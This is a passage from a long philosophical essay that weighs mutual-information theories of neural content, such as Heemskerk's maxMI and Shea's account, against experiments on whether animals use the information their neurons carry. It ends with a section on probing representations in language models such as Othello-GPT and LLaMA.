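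|---|---|---|
| eyes | 10% | 0.531 bits |
| mouth | 30% | 0.119 bits |
| ears | 40% | 0.029 bits |

The figure for the eyes is the same as for the face detector that is wrong one time in ten, and the other two are calculated the same way. All three rows can be true at once, for example if the features vary independently once we know whether the neuron is firing. The neuron carries correlational information about all three features, but if they are the only candidates, maxMI implies that it represents the distance between the eyes.

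### Why the comparison needs constraints

Without a limit on the values of R, we would count differences that only an experimenter could detect. Ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the retina, send spikes that all have the same voltage. Later cells therefore can't respond to differences in voltage, but they can respond to how often the spikes come, or perhaps to their exact timing. If a later cell responded only to every other spike, we should leave the remaining spikes out of R. Heemskerk accepts that a researcher has to choose which property of a cell to measure, but he regards the choice as a hypothesis about what affects later cells, which can be wrong.

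The limit on the candidates has a similar purpose. Some cells in the visual cortex respond best to a line with a particular orientation and a limited length. If a cell responds the same way to all lines above a certain length, dividing those lines further by length adds distinctions that don't affect its response.

This limit still allows for complex objects. Suppose cells A and B each have several states, and a third cell responds only when A is in state 2 and B in state 1, or A is in state 1 and B in state 3. The third cell then responds the same way to two quite different inputs. Many steps of this kind could make a cell respond the same way to a rock wherever its image falls on the retina and whatever the lighting. The rock can then be a candidate, even though no single receptor in the eye can detect rocks.

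There are still too many candidates. The number of photons that reach a receptor depends on the brightness of the light, which depends on more distant things, and we could treat any of these as a variable. Which one has the most mutual information with R depends on which ones we compare, so Heemskerk uses the function of the surrounding part of the brain to limit the set. In his example of picking up a mug, he may represent a mug handle with his glasses on and only something vaguely handle-like without them. Either representation would let him pick up a mug that is close enough, so the function leaves both as candidates. Mutual information is supposed to show which one he represents.

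Heemskerk prefers causal-role function to etiological function because brain areas can take on new roles. He discusses a review in which Bedny reports that areas that normally serve vision are active in blind people while they solve spoken equations, and more active when the equations are harder. These areas also respond more strongly to sentences with more complex grammar. Evolution didn't select them for grammar, and perhaps no reward reinforced this use either, since other inputs may have taken over when visual signals were missing. Heemskerk also cites an experiment in which von Melchner and colleagues redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets to the auditory system. The ferrets could then perform visual tasks, and the researchers ascribed visual functions to the auditory system.

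Hacohen objects that causal-role functions depend on what a scientist wants to explain. The same cells in V1 help an animal detect both orientation and contrast, so their content might seem to depend on which ability we study. Heemskerk replies that the cells can have both contents, because different later areas can use each of them. Scientists choose which content to investigate, but their choice doesn't create either. This reply is reasonable, but it makes content relative to a capacity. A neuron has one candidate set, and so one maximum, for each capacity to which it contributes.

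### Error, ties and noise

Dretske required a signal to make its content certain, but maxMI requires only that no other candidate share more information with the representation. In the example, the neuron represents the distance between the eyes even though it sometimes fires when they are close together. Signals from elsewhere in the brain could also make it fire, perhaps when the person reads a description of a face. The content stays the same as long as the eyes remain the best candidate.

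Heemskerk also wants to explain error as a failure of function, which is difficult if a part's function is whatever it now contributes. He answers that a part can have a function because other parts with the same physical structure perform it in similar systems, or would perform it in the right conditions. If every heart on Earth stopped at once, a visiting scientist could still discover what hearts do by applying electricity to one and seeing it pump blood.

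He argues that neuroscientists need some notion of failure like this. Almeida and colleagues studied a patient who saw one side of every face as distorted. When they turned a face upside down, the distortion stayed on the same facial features. They concluded that healthy people also encode faces relative to the face's own axes. This inference makes sense only if the patient's brain was doing the same task as healthy brains, but badly.

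But this account of failure fits poorly with the case of blind people. Their visual cortex presumably has much the same physical structure as the tissue sighted people use for vision. By Heemskerk's criterion, it would then have a visual function that it fails to perform, even while it processes grammar well. He could accept that it has two functions, but he preferred causal roles because they make a function depend only on what something contributes now, and the visual function would not. The ordinary mistakes of a noisy neuron don't raise this problem, since they can occur when nothing has gone wrong with its function.

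If several candidates share the highest value, Heemskerk includes all of them in what he calls the representation's "content profile". He thinks this indeterminacy is harmless unless it prevents us from explaining the capacity. But it could still leave some errors undefined. Suppose the neuron were wrong about the mouth only 10% of the time, so that the mouth tied with the eyes. If the neuron fired at a face with widely spaced eyes and a narrow mouth, it would be right about one feature and wrong about the other. The profile would not determine whether the response as a whole was an error.

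Noise can also destroy distinctions as signals travel from the senses to later areas. Random heat can set off a photoreceptor, for example, without any light. Heemskerk replies that scientists often explain how something works under ideal conditions, and that R could carry all the relevant distinctions under those conditions even if some are lost on a particular occasion. This is a sensible way to treat occasional heat noise, but it is less clear what it implies for a neuron whose connections always prevent it from distinguishing two things, because a neuron without that limitation may be a different neuron.

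### Is probability-raising enough?

In a reply to reviewers of his book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, published under the same title, Shea defends correlational information against the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who had objected that it was too weak and recommended mutual information instead. Shea answers that he doesn't need a strong correlation, because other parts of his theory narrow down the candidate contents. The contents of a system's states must make sense of the computations it performs on them, and they must help to explain how its behaviour became established.

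Shea's example is a cell in a rat's brain that fires at a place in a maze from which the rat has learned to reach food. The firing also raises the probability that there is a black dot on the floor and that certain landmarks are visible at certain angles. As with the retinal pattern and the face, these correlations help the rat only because the dot and the landmarks indicate the place. So the cell represents the place, even if its firing depends more strongly on the view.

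He also points out that mutual information is very liberal, and that it relates a whole set of internal states to a whole set of conditions, so it doesn't directly determine what one particular pattern of firing means.

This objection applies to maxMI as well. Heemskerk concludes that the active neuron represents the distance between the eyes, but that distance is a variable, and the neuron can be in error only if it represents the distance as having a particular value. A defender could add the second step that Roche and Sober consider and use pointwise mutual information to select the value "far apart". But then maximal mutual information alone doesn't give the neuron a content that can be true or false.

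Shea's last reply is that mutual information is more useful for explaining why the brain uses one code rather than another. This is the subject of infomax, the hypothesis that sensory systems transmit as much information as they can with limited resources. For example, neighbouring photoreceptors often receive similar amounts of light, so sending both signals separately would be repetitive. The retina can remove much of the repetition by sending something like the sum and difference of the two signals.

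Heemskerk agrees that infomax explains this, but distinguishes it from his own theory. We can write the two as

infomax: choose the code f that maximises I(E; f(E))

maxMI: choose the item E that maximises I(E; R)

In infomax, we hold the outside world fixed and look for the best code, whereas in maxMI we hold the neuron fixed and look for the item to which it is most closely related. According to maxMI, even a neuron with a wasteful code can have a content.

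Heemskerk suggests that he and Shea are answering different questions. Shea wants contents that explain why a kind of behaviour became established, whereas Heemskerk wants contents that explain how a system performs a task now. Correlations are enough for Shea's purpose because natural selection and learning can work on them. This makes the two theories less opposed than they seem, but it gives no reason to think that the strongest correlation is the one that explains performance, since a weaker one might matter more to the task.

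### Do neuroscientists already assume the theory?

Heemskerk's main evidence is that three methods for discovering what neurons represent seem to assume maxMI. One is the spike-triggered average. Researchers show an animal many random patterns of black and white dots and keep those that make a neuron spike. Averaging the brightness of each dot across these patterns gives a single picture of what tends to trigger the neuron.

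Schyns and colleagues did something similar with people, showing them random patterns and falsely telling them that some contained hidden faces. The average of the patterns that people identified as faces looked very much like a face, even though no individual pattern needed to.

The connection with maxMI depends on assuming that the variables are Gaussian (normally distributed). Heemskerk relies on a textbook in which Stone states that the average is a maximum-likelihood estimate under mild conditions and, for Gaussian variables, maximises mutual information. Heemskerk takes this to mean that the method finds the item with the most mutual information whenever the stimuli are Gaussian, but Gaussian stimuli alone are not enough to guarantee that result.

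Suppose the brightness of a dot follows a normal distribution around grey, and a neuron fires whenever the dot is more than one standard deviation brighter or darker than grey. The dots that trigger the neuron average out to grey, which is also what we would expect if the dot had no effect on firing. But the dot completely determines whether the neuron fires. The neuron fires about 31.7% of the time, so its response has an entropy of 0.90 bits, all of which is information about the dot. Whether averaging finds the maximum therefore depends on how the neuron responds as well as on the stimuli.

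Heemskerk replies to a related worry about stimuli that aren't Gaussian. Researchers treat the distortions these stimuli cause as errors to correct, and a review by Schwartz and colleagues recommends comparing mutual information directly in such cases, although this is more complicated. He infers that researchers were looking for the maximum all along. But whatever their view of content, they would also want to correct the distortions if they were only trying to find out which features affect the neuron.

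The method of maximally informative dimensions provides better evidence, because it uses mutual information explicitly. A neuron might respond to a picture of a house because of its colour, its square windows or the angle of its roof. Sharpee and colleagues describe each picture by a list of numbers, s, and look for a set of weights, v, that makes

I(response; v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + … )

as large as possible. The weighted sum is a single dimension along which the pictures differ, and the researchers can add further dimensions if one isn't enough. Unlike the spike-triggered average, the method works with natural images, whose brightness values are neither Gaussian nor independent.

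However, the researchers look for only a small number of dimensions. Adding a dimension can never reduce the mutual information, for the same reason that bundling a face with a lamp couldn't, so they could keep every dimension if they wanted only the highest value. They leave most of them out because they want a simple description of what affects the neuron. So even here, they maximize mutual information over a limited set of candidates.

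The remaining method uses conditional mutual information to find out whether one feature accounts for the apparent effect of another. Heemskerk considers a response R and a feature Z such that, for every rival Y,

I(R;Y|Z) = 0

Once we know Z, none of the rivals gives us any more information about R. Philosophers say that Z screens off the rivals. He describes this as another way of saying that Z shares the most mutual information with R, but screening off is only sufficient for a maximum, not necessary. It is sufficient because it is the condition behind the data-processing inequality, so Z shares at least as much information with R as any rival does. It isn't necessary because, in the example with the face, the eyes share the most information with the neuron but don't screen off the mouth, which would still give information about the neuron to someone who already knew the distance between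 the eyes. If the features vary independently once we know the neuron's state, the neuron shares 0.575 bits with the eyes and mouth together, which is 0.044 bits more than it shares with the eyes alone.

Heemskerk allows for such cases by combining features into a new candidate, or by including several in the content profile. In the example, the eyes and mouth together would replace the eyes alone, and adding the ears would raise the total to 0.584 bits. The procedure continues until nothing in the permitted set provides further information. The neuron then represents a combination of all three features instead of the distance between the eyes, as in the original result.

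He cites a study by Liu and colleagues as an example of the method. They found that some facial movements carry information about both the kind of emotion and its intensity. A furrowed brow, for instance, can indicate both disgust and its strength. But in that study the facial movements correspond to the representation, and the emotion that viewers perceive corresponds to the content. The study shows that conditional mutual information can separate several things that one signal indicates, but it provides no direct evidence about how scientists assign contents to neurons.

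Other practices fit the restriction by function. Earlier work had linked the inferotemporal cortex to object recognition, so Chang and Tsao looked there for a code for facial identity. They used this idea of what the region does to guide their search for the features its cells respond to. Heemskerk admits that researchers don't always check whether later areas can read the information the researchers find, which means that much of the field follows his theory only in part.

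He contrasts maxMI with the view that any correlation is enough for content. He argues that if neuroscientists held that view, they would be satisfied with any change in a neuron's firing, whereas they look for the stimulus it responds to best. But Shea doesn't hold that view either. A supporter of Shea or Neander would also want to know what a neuron responds to best, because that is useful evidence about how it contributes to behaviour. The methods show that neuroscientists care about strong correlations, but they don't show that neuroscientists identify content with the strongest one.

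### What the maximum contributes

Heemskerk gives another reason for maxMI, which is that the maximum identifies the item about which the system has available information. His notion of availability includes information that takes several steps to extract, so it is wider than explicit availability. The argument begins with the definition of mutual information:

I(E;R) = H(E) − H(E|R)

He says minimising the remaining uncertainty, H(E|R), maximises the mutual information. We can therefore keep replacing E with candidates that leave less uncertainty. Apart from noise, we should end with an item whose every value affects the system's processing.

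This would follow if every candidate had the same entropy H(E), but their entropies can differ. Suppose every face has exactly one nose. Looking at the neuron leaves no uncertainty about the number of noses, but there was none before, so the neuron carries no information about it. Or suppose that one face in a hundred has a scar, which is unrelated to the neuron's firing. Only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about the scar remain, compared with 0.469 bits about the eyes, yet the neuron carries no information about the scar either.

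High mutual information also doesn't show that every difference in E affects the system. Suppose there are eight equally likely distances between the eyes, four small and four large, and the neuron's response depends only on whether the distance is small or large. The neuron shares 0.531 bits with the exact distance and the same amount with the simpler variable, "close together or far apart". Mutual information therefore can't distinguish the two variables, even though most differences in the exact distance don't affect the neuron's response. We would exclude the exact distance because the neuron can't discriminate its values, but it may remain a candidate if we judge discrimination by what the animal's senses can detect.

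The restriction to values that later areas can read does more to ensure that the information is available. Suppose another cell reads the neuron's firing perfectly. That cell then has 0.531 bits of information about the eyes, 0.119 bits about the mouth and 0.029 bits about the ears. There is less information about the mouth than about the eyes, but it is just as available. So availability doesn't explain why the neuron should represent only the eyes.

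The limits on the candidate set also have to deal with near causes. Heemskerk replies to the data-processing inequality by denying that perception is a simple chain. Feedback and stored information can enter at later stages, so a late state may carry more information about an object than about a nearer cause. This would happen if a face were present half of the time, the brain stored the results of three separate glimpses, each right 80% of the time independently of the others, and a later state followed the majority.

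| Candidate | Information shared with the later state |
|---|---|
| any one glimpse | 0.366 bits |
| the face | 0.518 bits |
| all three glimpses together | 1 bit |

The later state shares more information with the face than with any single glimpse, so stored information can help a distant object rank above nearer ones. But the three glimpses together determine the later state completely and share more information with it than the face does. If those glimpses are candidates, the theory still chooses them. Heemskerk says that an explanation of face recognition needs to mention faces, and that the system must in fact use information about the distant item. This may be a good reason to exclude the glimpses, but it comes from the capacity we want to explain, not from the amount of information.

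Choosing the candidate with the most mutual information is useful when the constraints leave only a few distinct candidates. Suppose we know that a neuron helps with face recognition, and that it could do so by registering the eyes, the mouth or the ears. If its firing carries 0.531 bits about the eyes, 0.119 about the mouth and 0.029 about the ears, maxMI implies that it represents the eyes, which experiments can test. Even then, the neuron may do its job through a weaker correlation. Suppose a monkey uses the neuron's firing only to tell whether another monkey's mouth is wide open, which would be a threat. Responding to the firing helps because it matches the state of the mouth 70% of the time. If the candidates include only features of the mouth, the neuron represents the mouth. But the distance between the eyes also predicts the state of the mouth to some extent in this example, so it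 could in principle help the monkey detect a threat. If that is enough to make it a candidate, maxMI implies that the neuron represents the eyes, even though the monkey uses it to detect an open mouth.

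## Experiments on whether carried information is used

A monkey could use a neuron's firing only to notice that a face has an open mouth, even if the firing depends more strongly on the distance between the face's eyes. Recording from the neuron while the monkey looks at pictures isn't enough to reveal this. Experimenters also have to record what the monkey does, or change the neuron's activity and see whether the monkey's behaviour changes.

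### Four kinds of evidence

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the findings that neuroscientists offer when they claim that a neural response r represents a feature s. Three kinds of finding are statistical, with n standing for any other features in the experiment:

- Sensitivity is I(s;r) / H(s), the proportion of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
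- Specificity is I(s;r) / H(r), the proportion of the response's variability that the feature accounts for.
- Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). It equals 1 when the other features make no further difference to the response once we know s.

The remaining kind is functionality. A response is functional if later processes use the information about s that they get from it, for example to choose an action. Pohl and colleagues give no formula for this, because use is causal and shared information can't establish it.

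The neuron that adds ten spikes for a face and one for a lit lamp has a sensitivity to faces of 1, because its response removes all uncertainty about the face. Its specificity is 0.5, because the response has 2 bits of entropy and the face accounts for one of them. Its invariance to the lamp is 0, because once we know whether there is a face, the lamp accounts for all the remaining entropy. But this low invariance describes the spikes as an experimenter counts them. The monkey's brain didn't count them that way, since its only readout ignored the lamp.

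The scores also depend on which features the experimenters include. Pohl and colleagues imagine a search for a neural response that represents the ripeness of apples, in a variety whose red apples tend to be ripe. If half the apples are ripe and colour matches ripeness nine times in ten, a response that only copies colour still has a sensitivity to ripeness of 0.531. Among apples of a single colour, that response carries no information about ripeness. An experimenter who did not vary colour independently of ripeness would miss this.

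Dividing by an entropy matters for theories that pick out content by the strongest dependence. For a fixed response, H(r) is the same whatever feature we consider, so specificity ranks features exactly as mutual information does. Sensitivity ranks them differently, because a more detailed feature has more uncertainty to remove. For the DOG population described earlier, the figures are these:

| Feature | Information shared with DOG | Entropy of the feature | Sensitivity |
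|---|---|---|---|
| "dog or fox", or neither | 0.389 bits | 0.881 bits | 0.44 |
| dog, or not | 0.401 bits | 0.722 bits | 0.56 |
| dog, fox, or neither | 0.463 bits | 1.157 bits | 0.40 |
| large dog, small dog, fox, or neither | 0.473 bits | 1.357 bits | 0.35 |

A theory that maximised sensitivity would therefore give "dog" as the content here, whereas maximising mutual information gave the most detailed description. It would still favour near causes over distant ones. In the chain from face to retinal pattern to neuron, the face and the pattern each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the neuron's sensitivity is 0.53 to the pattern and 0.32 to the face.

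Pohl and colleagues neither propose such a theory nor rank the four kinds of evidence. They point out that, by the data-processing inequality, sensitivity cannot rise from early to later stages of processing, while specificity and invariance for complex features such as object category tend to rise. If neuroscientists looked only for the most information about an object's category, they would never have a reason to prefer the inferotemporal cortex to the retina.

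### Information shared by stimulus, response and choice

Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) observe in *Cracking the neural code for sensory perception* that neuroscientists have mostly studied how neural activity encodes stimuli separately from how it informs choices. They suggest reserving the term "neural code" for the features of activity whose sensory information the animal uses to guide its behaviour. In their test, an experimenter decodes the stimulus from the neural response on each trial and checks whether the animal answers correctly more often when the decoding is right. If so, the information in the response seems to matter for the answer.

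The result depends on the decoder, which may not resemble anything in the brain. Decoding also discards part of the data, because it keeps only the most likely stimulus on each trial. In *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017) therefore look for a measure in bits that needs no decoder. Their measure, intersection information, is the part of the information between stimulus S and response R that also informs the choice C. Philippe Schyns's research group also uses a redundancy measure to find the information shared by a stimulus, a brain response and a decision.

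The simplest candidate for such a measure is the co-information,

I(S;R) − I(S;R|C)

which is the amount by which the information between stimulus and response shrinks once we know the choice. The trouble is that it can be negative. Suppose a mouse licks a spout only when a tone sounds and it is thirsty. The tone and the thirst are independent, each is present half of the time, and a neuron fires whenever the mouse is thirsty. The neuron carries no information about the tone. But if we know that the mouse didn't lick, hearing the tone tells us that it wasn't thirsty, so the tone and the neuron share 0.189 bits given the choice. The co-information is −0.189 bits.

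Pica and colleagues use a definition of redundancy that avoids negative values. To find how much information S and R share about C, they consider every joint distribution in which the pairs S and C, and R and C, have the same probabilities as in the data, and take the highest co-information that any of these distributions has. In the mouse example, this gives 0.311 bits, which is everything that either the tone or the thirst reveals about licking. That is still wrong for their purpose, since a neuron that carries no information about the tone can't be passing any on. So they also calculate the information that R and C share about S, and keep the smaller of the two results:

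intersection information = min{ shared information about C in S and R, shared information about S in R and C }

For the thirsty mouse, the second quantity is 0 because the neuron doesn't help predict the tone, so the intersection information is also 0. Intersection information never exceeds the information between any two of the three variables. It is also 0 when a response encodes the stimulus but has no relation to the choice. The same is true when a response relates to both only in unconnected ways, for example when a neuron's firing reflects both the stimulus and an unrelated bias towards one answer.

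### Which signals go with the answer

The simplest way to bring behaviour into an experiment is to compare correct answers with mistakes. Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007) did this in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out*, the study of shape category mentioned earlier. They found that information about shape category was associated with correct answers in a later visual region but not in the early visual areas.

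This is good evidence about the later region, but weaker evidence that the brain doesn't use the early patterns. Suppose an early area always carries the right category, and a later area copies it correctly nine times in ten and determines the answer. The early pattern is equally clear on correct and incorrect trials, because every mistake arises after it, yet the person would be guessing without the early area. Intersection information handles this case better because it shows that, of the 1 bit the early area carries about the category, 0.531 bits also inform the answer.

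Researchers have mainly used touch to test whether the brain uses the exact times of spikes or only their number. Luna and colleagues (2005) had monkeys compare the frequencies of two vibrations on the skin, and recorded from the primary somatosensory cortex, where touch signals first reach the cortex. Both the intervals between spikes and several kinds of spike count carried enough information to tell the frequencies apart. But only a spike count weighted towards the first 250 milliseconds of each vibration varied with the monkeys' choices from trial to trial.

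An experiment on rats gave a different result. Zuo and colleagues (2015) trained rats to tell rough textures from smoother ones with their whiskers, and Pica and colleagues later reanalysed the recordings of 299 cells in the same cortical area. They gave each trial a rate score, which counts every spike equally, and a timing score, which weights each spike by when it occurs. The weights in the timing score averaged zero, so it contained no information about the rate, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated. The rats chose correctly 76.9% of the time, so there were enough mistakes to separate the texture from the choice.

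Pica and colleagues also analysed recordings from mice that heard a sound on the left or right and reported its side by turning in a virtual corridor. The recordings covered 329 neurons in the auditory cortex and 384 in the posterior parietal cortex, which links the senses with movement. The table gives averages per neuron, in thousandths of a bit.

| Signal | About the stimulus | About the choice | Intersection information |
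|---|---|---|---|
| rats: spike timing | 9 | 16 | 7 |
| rats: firing rate | 8.5 | 3 | 3 |
| mice: auditory cortex | 10 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| mice: posterior parietal cortex | 5 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

In the rats, timing and rate carry about the same amount of information about texture, so a theory based only on stimulus information gives no reason to prefer either. But about 80% of the texture information in the timing also informs the choice, compared with about a third for the rate. The rate's share is low because the rate hardly predicts the choice, though all the information it does carry about the choice is also about the texture. Timing predicts the choice much better than it predicts the texture, and more than half of its information about the choice is unrelated to the texture. That part could come from the rat's attention or from a habit of favouring one side.

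These are very small quantities. If both answers are equally common and equally prone to error, a rat that is right 76.9% of the time gives answers that carry 0.22 bits about the correct one. The timing of an average cell accounts for about 3% of that. The comparison between the codes is also slightly uneven, because Pica and colleagues chose the weights in the timing score to capture as much texture information as possible, while the rate score had nothing to adjust. The title of the original study describes the contributions of timing and rate as complementary, so it would be a mistake to conclude that rats ignore the rate.

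The rat results also don't show that Luna and colleagues were wrong about monkeys, because the species differ and judging a frequency is a different task from judging a texture. More generally, *Survey of temporal coding of sensory information* cautions that when an animal only has to choose between two answers, many codes could support its performance, so it is hard to determine which one the brain uses. Tasks with many finely graded stimuli are more revealing, because a candidate code then has to match everything the animal can and can't distinguish.

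The figures for the mice are harder to assess. Pica and colleagues report that the parietal neurons have more intersection information than the auditory ones, and that the probability that this difference is due to chance is below one in a million. But the averages differ by only 1.3 thousandths of a bit, and each has a margin of 0.8 thousandths. If these margins are standard errors, as they appear to be in the other comparisons, the difference is only slightly larger than its own standard error and could easily be due to chance. The proportions look more convincing, with intersection information making up 73% of the stimulus information in the parietal cortex and 24% in the auditory cortex, but they also have wide margins.

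### Larger groups of neurons

An animal doesn't make its choices with one cell, but the methods for single cells need far too many trials to work on large groups. So Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *MINT*, first use a classifier to summarise what a group of neurons indicates about the stimulus, then calculate the intersection information of that summary. They applied this method to 12 recordings, each of 20 auditory cortex neurons, from mice that had learned to discriminate tones.

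For single neurons, about 90% of the stimulus information also informed the choice, but the proportion fell in larger groups. About 23 neurons would be enough to account for how well the mice told the tones apart if all the stimulus information counted, and about 34 if only the intersection information did. Both numbers are extrapolated from a fitted curve, since each recording had only 20 neurons. The researchers selected these neurons because they carried information relevant to the task, so the 90%, which is far above the 24% in the other group of mice, probably isn't typical of the auditory cortex.

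Lorenz and colleagues also compared the combination of activity that best separates the stimuli with the one that best separates the choices. For most pairs of neurons, the two differed by a small angle. They suggest this explains why the mice used most but not all of the information, since a readout along a slightly different direction misses some of it.

The proportion falls with group size because the information related to choice is more redundant across neurons. Removing this redundancy would let a few neurons transmit more information, but the repetition may protect the animal's choice from noise in any single cell. Shin (2026), in *The neural code of perceptual inference*, argues that researchers have judged neural codes too much by efficiency and too little by robustness because they treat perception as faithful transmission rather than as the interpretation of uncertain evidence.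 If so, an animal may not rely on the most informative code.

One can also replace the choice with activity in another brain area. Lorenz and colleagues measure how much information about a particular feature reaches one area from another by looking for information that the receiving area has now but didn't have before, and that the sending area had earlier. They tested this on electrical recordings from the scalps of 15 people, who had to detect faces in mostly covered pictures. Activity passed between the two hemispheres in both directions, but information about whether the face's left eye was visible went only from right to left, and information about the right eye only from left to right. This comes closer to showing that one part of the brain receives what another part carries. But an unrecorded third area that sent the same information to both sides, but later to one of them, would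 produce the same pattern.

### Why predicting the choice is not enough

Suppose cell A indicates whether there is a face and is right nine times in ten, and the monkey's answer always follows A. Cell B receives a perfect copy of A's activity but sends no output to other cells. The two cells then have the same statistics, since each carries 0.531 bits of information about whether there is a face, 1 bit about the monkey's answer, and 0.531 bits of intersection information. Silencing A would leave the monkey unable to do the task, while silencing B would make no difference.

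Pohl and colleagues' apple example includes two brain areas that carry information about the apple and about whether the person will eat it, but don't contribute to the decision. One only receives spillover from the area that represents ripeness, and the other monitors the person's own decision. Signals can also run backwards. In a study by Wilming and colleagues, activity reflecting the choice fed back from motor areas into early visual areas, so a visual response may partly reflect a decision already under way.

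If the stimulus is held constant, it can't explain why neural activity and choices vary together. Bradley and colleagues showed monkeys the flat projection of a transparent rotating cylinder, which seems to turn one way and then the other although the picture is equally compatible with both. Activity in the middle temporal area (MT), where many neurons respond to a particular direction of motion, predicted which direction the animals reported. Something else in the brain could still have affected both MT and the report. The rat experiment has a similar problem, since the way a rat moves its whiskers on a given trial might affect both the timing of the spikes and the choice. Pica and colleagues acknowledge that intersection information can't distinguish a signal that causes the choice from one that only correlates with the cause.

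They also claim that a neural feature with no intersection information can't contribute to performance, but it can contribute in combination with another feature. In the earlier example, two cells fire independently, and a face is present exactly when only one of them fires. If the monkey's brain combines their signals correctly, the monkey makes no mistakes. Yet each cell alone carries no information about the face or the answer, so each has zero intersection information, while the pair has 1 bit. Silencing either cell would reduce the monkey to guessing. Zero intersection information therefore rules out a cell only as a source of information on its own.

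Lorenz and colleagues analysed recordings of 43 to 104 neurons from the hippocampus of mice running along a virtual track. A nonlinear classifier extracted about 80% more information about the animal's position than a linear one. When the researchers shuffled the trials to destroy the relations between neurons, the information extracted by the nonlinear classifier fell by about 80%. Much of the information was therefore in how the neurons fired together, where an analysis of single cells would miss it. These results don't show whether anything in the mouse uses these relations.

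### Changing the activity

To find out whether the brain uses the information that a neural signal carries, experimenters have to change the signal. Salzman, Britten and Newsome did this in 1990 in the middle temporal visual area (MT). They stimulated neurons that respond most strongly to a particular direction of motion while monkeys judged which way a display was moving. The stimulation biased the monkeys' reports towards those neurons' preferred direction.

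The monkeys' answers changed in a way that matches the information the neurons normally carry. Later processes evidently treated the extra activity as a sign of motion in the direction those neurons normally indicate, although the display hadn't changed. If the monkeys had only become worse at the task, the electrode might have disturbed some process unrelated to motion. Pohl and colleagues count the change in answers as evidence that MT is functional as a representation of motion direction.

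Other interventions give different kinds of evidence. Chemical lesions of MT in monkeys, and magnetic suppression of the corresponding area in people, specifically impaired motion perception. This shows that the area matters for seeing motion, but not how later areas interpret its signals. Stimulating the lateral intraparietal area changed how quickly monkeys reported a direction, which fits the hypothesis that activity there represents the strength of the evidence. Stimulating the frontal eye field increased the information about the stimulus in neurons of the visual area V4 that respond to the same part of the visual field. This effect on later neural processing also counts as use, even if no one observes a change in behaviour.

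Panzeri and colleagues recommend combining such interventions with intersection information. The statistics would identify which features of activity are worth changing, and the intervention would show whether changing them affects behavior. For the rats, the most direct test would be to shift the times of spikes without changing their number and see whether the animals judge textures differently. If they didn't, the timing would probably be like cell B.

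Even a successful experiment cannot distinguish between some candidates for content. If a monkey reports upward motion when an electrode excites the right neurons, it would do so whether those neurons represent motion in the world or motion across the retina. Both kinds of motion normally cause the same activity, and later processes respond to that activity in the same way.

### Language models and look-up tables

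Researchers can record and alter every internal state of an artificial neural network, which is impossible with a brain. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether large language models, networks that learn to predict text, work with representations or merely look up stored responses. On Yetman's account, an internal state R of a system S represents a feature z if four conditions hold:

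- R carries information about z, so that their mutual information is above zero.
- S can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it enables S to behave robustly in ways related to z, which means that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

Yetman claims that these conditions are jointly sufficient but leaves open whether each is necessary. They are meant to exclude states that merely carry information. A map of Toronto also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but someone who navigates by the map does nothing that relates to the ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

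A model's success on cases absent from its training data is one reason to doubt that it only looks things up. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. It proposed legal moves 99.99% of the time. When they trained it again without a quarter of the game's possible continuations, its moves were still legal 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, many of which it could not have memorised.

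Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour names with numerical codes, all from one part of the colour spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired the names and codes at random. To rule out memorisation, they also rotated the whole colour space, which changed every pair but kept the relations between colours. The model then scored 36%.

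Yetman nevertheless denies that any behaviour proves the presence of a representation. A driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have a map, but she may instead have tried every street, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there from anywhere nearby. She could also have a good map and fail to arrive because of roadworks. One has to look inside the system to decide between these explanations.

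### Probes and what they miss

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the values its internal units take for a given input. For example, to find out whether a layer of a translation model carries information about the language of a sentence, they feed that layer's activations to the probe and adjust it until its guesses about the language stop improving. If the remaining error is low, the layer carries the information.

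A powerful probe can succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this with control tasks, in which they assigned labels to words at random and trained the same kind of probe to predict them. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can only do well by memorising which word has which label. If a probe identifies parts of speech with 95% accuracy but learns random labels almost as well, its success shows more about its ability to memorise than about the network.

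Even a simple probe may find the wrong feature. Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes on the activations of LLaMA, a language model from Meta, as it processed six sets of true and false statements. The probes were 72% to 97% accurate and seemed to have found where the model represents truth. On negated versions of the same statements, accuracy dropped sharply, in some cases below chance. The probes had apparently learned a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original sets, much as the response to colour correlated with ripeness.

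Yetman replies that a network may represent a feature that is only indirectly correlated with its activations, and compares this with early visual activity, which responds directly to patterns on the retina but serves the perception of objects. That is fair, but it makes the probe's result compatible with several contents. The probe identifies a group of correlated features, and something else has to determine which of them the network represents.

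There is a more serious gap between what a probe can decode and what the network can use. Yetman argues that a large nonlinear network could learn anything that a small linear probe can learn, so the network can exploit any information that such a probe decodes. But the network may not have learned to do so. Suppose a probe finds the language of a sentence along a direction v in the activations, and the next layer computes weighted sums of those activations. If the weights cancel out any change along v, the difference between English and French along v has no effect on the sums. With its present connections, the network can't extract the information from that direction. In the terms used here, the probe has found carried information in a convenient form, but only the later connections determine whether that information is available.

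### Removing and changing what a probe finds

The natural next step is to remove the information and see whether the output changes. If v has length 1 and h is the list of activations, subtracting the part of h that lies along v gives

h′ = h − (h · v) v

All inputs now have the same value along v, so the original probe is useless, but a new probe might find the same information along another direction. Researchers using iterative nullspace projection therefore train a probe, remove its direction and repeat until linear probes fail. A nonlinear probe may still succeed, as a decoder did with the two cells that carried information only in combination.

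If a researcher removes information about parts of speech from a model and it then writes ungrammatical sentences, the model probably used that information. If it only starts confusing dogs with horses, the removal has damaged something else. Yetman cites a check from Harding, who tests whether probes for other properties still work after the intervention. When they fail, the same activations may have carried information about both the removed property and the others, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

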